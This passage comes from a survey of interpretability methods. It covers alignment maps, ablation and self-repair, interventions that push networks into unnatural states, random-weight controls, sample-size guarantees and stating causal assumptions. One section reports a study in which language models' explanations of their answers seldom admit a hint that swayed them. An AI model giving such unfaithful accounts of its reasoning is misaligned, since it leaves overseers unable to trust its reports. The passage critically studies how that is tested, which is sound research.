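The same difficulty arose in an earlier debate about probes, which are small programs that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can memorise the answers. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a solution. They could assess alignment maps in similar ways. A simple map that scores 95 per cent is surely better evidence than a very complex one that scores 100, but nobody has established how much extra accuracy would justify a given increase in complexity.

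Requiring simplicity won't always leave only one explanation, either. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to subsets of neurons without first re-encoding the layers, and still found several explanations that passed the test.

Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. In the experiment with names, the test sentences were always new but reused names from training, and they did not expose an empty map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100 per cent and linear maps did reasonably well.

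Geiger and colleagues think that good explanations, unlike merely correct ones, generalise. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike, and we think she does this by comparing each pair first. We should then expect her to succeed with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

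In the experiment with two known algorithms, the non-linear maps were scored on newly generated inputs, and the wrong algorithm still passed. Success on new inputs may therefore show that a map captures something real in the network without showing which of the two algorithms the network uses. It would help to choose new inputs that differ from the old ones in ways that are irrelevant to the algorithm.

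A philosopher might instead require the variables to be genuine representations. On the criteria Geiger and colleagues use, part of a system represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can misrepresent the thing. These criteria seem to exclude the idle D₁, which carries information about the first pair that the system never uses, but they don't exclude B₁. If changing D₁ and D₂ together counts as changing B₁, then changing B₁ does affect the answer, and Geiger and colleagues accept that the system represents, in this indirect sense, whether the first pair is equal. The criteria can exclude B₁ only if we have some other way to decide which changes count.

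An appeal to representation also needs a standard of simplicity, because networks can make errors. If a network occasionally treats an unequal pair as equal, a more complicated algorithm with those mistakes built in would fit it perfectly, and on that algorithm the network misrepresents nothing. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits slightly worse.

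### Accepting a class of explanations

Perhaps we should not insist on a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could ask only that an explanation predict what a network does or help people control it. This is enough for some questions. For example, we can say that Alpaca checks whether a price is above the lower bound and leave open whether it also checks the upper bound separately.

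Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to establish that two networks work the same way without first stating how either works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering components that do not matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer and 1 if they are closer half the time.

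They tried this on six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count. With 100 networks for each program, the average score was 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with names, the average was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

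If this method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with the same interpretation. But it has some of the problems it is meant to avoid. It measures resemblance by how well a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's. And to make the variants, researchers must already know which components matter, although a network can have several circuits that seem to perform the task.

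Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start from a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. Their procedure repeatedly finds an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, carries it out on the real system and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no permitted intervention up to a certain cost would distinguish the remaining candidates. Several may be left, but if the original set included the true model, they all correctly predict the result of every such intervention, within a small tolerance.

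In their experiment, each image contains three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two sets the label: the left one if the first is below 5, and the right one otherwise. The correct label is 1 if that digit is at least 5. In the images observed, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could use shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no mistakes on new ones of the same kind. But when a single digit was edited, their answers differed from the shape-based label 26 per cent of the time, because they had learned to use colour. More images of the same kind would not have revealed this, but a single edit can. For example, if the first digit is a 7 and the right one is a 9, painting the 9 green changes the answer of a network that uses colour but not of one that uses shape.

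When edits up to a moderate cost were permitted, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. In all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates, the remaining models correctly predicted the result of every permitted intervention.

The condition about the true model is essential. Khanzadeh and colleagues also built networks that bypass a unit that, according to every candidate, records the size of the first digit. Overwriting this unit has no effect, but every candidate implies that it would have one. The procedure tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, so it could easily miss their shared mistake. When overwriting the unit was permitted and the cost limit was 1, 97 per cent of runs ended in a false guarantee. Twenty further randomly chosen interventions exposed 69 per cent of these false guarantees.

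Anyone who accepts a class of explanations should therefore also test predictions that all its members share. The networks in this experiment were also unusually convenient because they had a single unit for each digit. If a network spreads the same information over many units, someone has to choose an alignment map before the procedure can begin, and the procedure's guarantee depends on how good that choice is.

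## Checking what an intervention on a network shows

Suppose a signal S, which is 0 or 1, reaches two units in a network, and the output is the larger of the two:

H₁ := S

H₂ := S

Y := max(H₁, H₂)

When S is 1, setting either unit to 0 leaves Y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers Y to 0. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although Y depends only on these two units.

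Now suppose the network also adds 5 whenever the two units differ:

Y := max(H₁, H₂) + 5 × |H₁ − H₂|

In normal use the units never differ, so Y still equals S. But if S is 1 and a researcher sets H₁ to 0, Y rises from 1 to 6.

| H₁ | H₂ | Y without the extra rule | Y with the extra rule | Occurs in normal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | No |
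| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Y would have been 6 if H₁ alone had been 0, and Woodward's account allows interventions that would never happen by themselves. But it would be a mistake to cite this effect in explaining how the network ordinarily gets from S to Y.

### Backups and apparent repairs

Attention layers in a language model move information between words, and each layer consists of several units called attention heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove one attention layer, another has a larger effect and partly makes up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single heads in several models, though the compensation is incomplete and varies from head to head. The drop in performance after removing a component can therefore understate how much that component was contributing.

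When removing a component lowers a network's score by less than the component contributed, the apparent "self-repair" may come from another component that was already offsetting part of that contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that component A adds 4 to the score of the right answer and component B subtracts half of whatever A adds, so the score is 4 − 2 = 2. If we remove A, B has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by 2 instead of 4. B follows the same equation as before, so it is not reacting to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair works like this. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, it identifies seven heads that act as counterweights in the intact network.

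Removing components in pairs would expose the redundancy of H₁ and H₂, but a network can have many pairs to try. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

Switching a unit on can distinguish between circuits that removing units cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with the same structure as the one without the extra rule. If we keep only H₁, only H₂ or both, the remaining circuit always gives the right answer. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because H₁ alone and H₂ alone are equally small. But if S is 0 and we set H₁ to 1, the output rises to 1, which a circuit containing only H₂ cannot predict. Setting H₂ to 1 rules out H₁ alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains. An interchange intervention sets a unit to 1 while S is 0 whenever the source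 has S = 1 and the base has S = 0.

This test puts the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. With the extra rule in place, the output would be 6. So an intervention that reveals a backup may also activate a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

One warning sign is that a unit's effect depends heavily on the state of other units. Without the extra rule, lowering H₁ from 1 to 0 changes Y by 0 if H₂ is 1 and by −1 if H₂ is 0. With the rule, it changes Y by +5 or −6. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measure of a component's effect, which researchers obtain by overwriting the component with its value from another run, includes such interactions. The paper finds problems with each obvious way of removing the interactions and suggests using them as a diagnostic. That seems sensible, since no single number could describe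 H₁'s effect in the network with the extra rule.

### States the network would not normally reach

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how often interventions produce unnatural states and when this matters. Swapping part of a state can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states are all the points within a distance of 1 from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin, so it is unnatural. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will sometimes produce an unnatural state unless every combination of the coordinates' natural values is itself natural.

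They also tested three common methods on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two kinds of input to a state, another replaces a state with a reconstruction from a list of learned features, and the third is distributed alignment search, which they ran on the price task that Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca. They compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. With all three methods, the altered states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other.

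An unnatural state can be harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second changes nothing later in the network. If only the sign of a number matters, replacing 3 with 7 is harmless, even if 7 never occurs with the rest of that state. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. The change that preserves the sum would not affect a claim about the network's answer, but it could undermine a claim about what one of the two activations contributes.

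In other cases an unnatural state can make a false hypothesis look true. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network decides between two classes by the sign of

Y := h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2

In normal use h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel out and only h₃ and h₄ affect Y. Take a base input with all four activations at 1, so that Y = 1, and a source input with activations 3, 3, −1 and −1, so that Y = −1. If we replace only the base's h₂ with the source's, Y becomes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. This matches the source's output, as we would expect if h₂ encoded the decision.

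This is more dangerous than a jump from 1 to 6 because the result looks normal. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks, although it could arise if the inputs vary in only a few ways. They also give an example in which an edit produces the expected answer by activating a unit that no natural input activates.

An edit may also have side effects only in some contexts. In an extension of that example, the edited network answers A, as intended, when a number representing the context is 0.7, but C when it is 0.9. The unedited network does not answer C at either value. Testing only at 0.7 would miss this side effect, and nobody can test every context.

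As a correction, Grant and colleagues propose penalising unnatural states while searching for an alignment. For each swap, they average some natural states that already have the values the swap should produce, and penalise altered states that are far from this average. On Alpaca's price task, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, replacing the usual training goal with a version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 per cent with either goal. Alignments that produced states closer to natural ones also did better on classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on these classes.

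These results are encouraging, but the second set comes from a very simple task. Grant and colleagues also point out that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and that the penalty applies to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A further problem is that no natural state has H₁ = 0 and H₂ = 1, so there are no states to average. It would be better to change both units together and treat them as one variable.

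Researchers disagree about how often hidden pathways mislead them in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes detection easier to study by giving real models extra pathways that have no effect on the ordinary test prompts. Researchers know which interventions activate these pathways, so they can check whether a proposed detector finds them.

In the meantime, researchers can at least report how much their interventions change the network's state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this for the language model Gemma 3. After each of three kinds of intervention, the altered state had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original (1 means exactly the same direction). Its length was 0.91 to 1.10 times the original, similar to the variation among most natural states (0.90 to 1.11). Interventions at other positions in the text changed the state about as much,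 but only those at one position had the effect in question, which is good evidence against general disruption. The evidence against a hidden pathway is weaker, because changing one activation among thousands may barely alter the direction or length of the whole state.

### Whether a location carries a particular variable

Overwriting part of a network may change its output because the network depends on that part for almost everything. Similarly, cutting the power to a radio's amplifier silences the news, but it would silence music too, because the amplifier is used for every broadcast rather than for the news in particular.

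Interchange interventions partly guard against this, because researchers predict a specific answer, such as a particular month, that disruption alone would rarely produce. The problem is worse when researchers measure only how much the output changed.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes comparing each intervention with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable. The evidence for the variable is then the difference

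effect of the intervention − effect of the control.

Eftekharizadeh applied this to models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet the models attributed their answers to the hint in at most 6.4 per cent of their explanations. The hint might still have influenced an explanation that didn't mention it. To check, he kept the answer fixed, changed which wrong option the hint named, and looked inside the models for signs that the explanation depended on the change.

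He first checked whether a few components accounted for most of the effect on the explanation. The best ones had 1.85 times the effect of randomly chosen components of the same kinds in the same layers, less than the factor of 2 he had required in advance. The effect was also too small relative to its variability to meet a second requirement.

He then copied internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved his measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying states from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect did not depend on which option the hint named. In a version that kept the texts the same length, the difference was −0.0017, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

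At first sight, the most convincing evidence came from directions in the models' activations that predicted which option the hint named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction accounted for about 95 per cent of the relevant variation. Erasing it shifted the next-word probabilities only 0.28 per cent as much as changing the hint did, though this was reliably more than erasing a random direction with similar geometry.

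For a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the record of which option each hint had named and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. Erasing this direction produced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect. The edits were similar in size, so the control's effect did not come from changing the network more. The control was imperfect because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared.

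The other two models gave even less support. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect, and one kind of edit to Qwen3-8B had about 0.01% of the effect of changing the hint. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test when he replaced the direction's value instead of erasing it. However, these edits were about three times as large as those for the scrambled control and twelve times as large as those for the random one, which could explain the difference. The design also leaves another possibility open, because changing the hint while keeping the answer fixed changes both which option the hint names and whether it agrees with the answer.

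Eftekharizadeh concludes only that he has not shown that the explanations depend on the hint. He is right to be cautious, because he edited one direction at one position, and the hint could have acted through another route. The study is more persuasive about method, because the result for Llama-3.2-3B would have looked like a modest success without the scrambled control.

### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

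In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Using standard analyses, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining networks need a similar check. The simplest one is to give a network random weights and run the whole analysis again. If we do this B times and k of the random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

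p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. With 100 the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

One of the paper's tests used small programs to predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The programs did better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than at the same layer in 100 networks with random weights. When the programs were used to identify parts of speech instead, they did significantly better than with the random networks only at the middle layers.

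The other layers may still contain the information, because the comparison measures only what training has added to them. Words such as "awful" indicate a lot about a review, and much of this information survives a pass through random layers. In the language model Pythia-160m, for example, the initial encoding of place names already predicted about 45 per cent of the variation in where the places are. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

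A control that uses a partly trained network can show when a result appears during training, and one that uses shuffled labels can show how well a method does when there is nothing to find. But beating any of these controls doesn't show that the network uses the information the method finds, and several incompatible explanations of a trained network might all beat them. Controls are most useful for exposing methods that succeed too easily, like the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues applied to untrained networks.

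### How much an accuracy score proves

A network might agree with a simple model on 95 of 100 swaps. With a sample that small, a standard guarantee that makes no assumptions about the pattern of errors allows the true rate to be as low as 81 per cent. To estimate the rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, this guarantee requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

swaps. At 95 per cent confidence, that means 738 swaps for a margin of 5 percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of 1.

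The guarantee holds only if the researcher chooses n in advance. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good tends to overestimate it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. They also let the researcher concentrate on likely failures, as long as the calculation gives those cases less weight to compensate. A version that exploits low variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments.

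Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on simplified versions of it. When each unit kept in a simplified version had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the original about 99 per cent of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. When the chance was 50 per cent, the same version agreed only 69 per cent of the time, and none of the simplified versions reached 90 per cent. An accuracy score therefore means little unless the researcher says how they chose the interventions.

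He also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on the task with names. Restoring 3 heads recovered about 96 per cent of the normal behaviour on average, and restoring 13 recovered about 97 per cent. He could certify at least 95 per cent for both, so a high certified score does not show that a circuit is complete or the only one.

As Asiaee says, his method makes an estimate reliable but cannot show that the estimate measures the right thing. In the network with the extra rule, for example, one could certify to any precision that changing H₁ alone adds 5 to the output.

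### Stating the assumptions

Inferring how a network works from a reliable effect requires further assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state them. For experiments that overwrite activations, they list the assumptions that the tested components include every relevant pathway, that the intervention doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the measured output reflects the behaviour in question. The two-unit network violates the first assumption if we test only H₁, and adding the extra rule violates the second as well.

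Lin and Liu audited ten papers that they chose to represent four research traditions. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Five used a score such as accuracy to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so in part.

In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people independently classified each paper and found no sections dedicated to stating assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the two people saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract is unlikely to show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. They agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57 per cent of cases, not much better than chance. The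 audit is therefore weak evidence about how common the problem is, although the case for stating assumptions does not depend on the counts.

Lin and Liu recommend that authors say whether they are making a causal claim, explain what kind of evidence supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Testing an assumption is probably the most important of these, because a list that nobody tests could easily become a formality.

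### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper with the same short title, apply a distinction of Pearl's between three kinds of causal question. They illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What one can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | Whether the model uses those activations to refuse |
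| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
| For one prompt that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | This change would have produced a refusal in this case | Whether it would do so for other prompts |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That proportion depends largely on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely, so the result is better evidence of unclear language than of false findings.

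Joshi and colleagues consider claims about what would have happened in a particular case very hard to verify. Such claims are easier to check for a network than for a person, because a researcher can repeat the run with the same random choices. The researcher must still decide what else to hold fixed. When S is 1 in the network without the extra rule, changing H₁ from 1 to 0 doesn't affect the output if H₂ stays at 1, but it does if H₂ is held at 0. So a change can be enough to produce an outcome without involving anything the outcome required.

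Before claiming that part of a network explains an answer, a researcher can go through the following list:

1. State the answer, the alternative to it, and the inputs that the claim covers.
2. Change components together as well as one at a time, and switch them on as well as off.
3. Compare the altered states with natural ones, and look for units that are normally silent.
4. Compare the effect with that of a control without the variable, and check that the edits are equally large.
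5. Repeat the analysis on networks with random weights.
6. Report the margin of error and how you chose the interventions.
7. List the assumptions and any rival explanations that the tests did not exclude.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B do not establish that the model uses the expert's hint when it explains its answer. Erasing a direction that predicts which option the hint named shifted the next-word probabilities by 0.28 per cent as much as changing the hint did. Erasing a direction from scrambled data produced 61 to 76 per cent of the shift caused by erasing the first direction.
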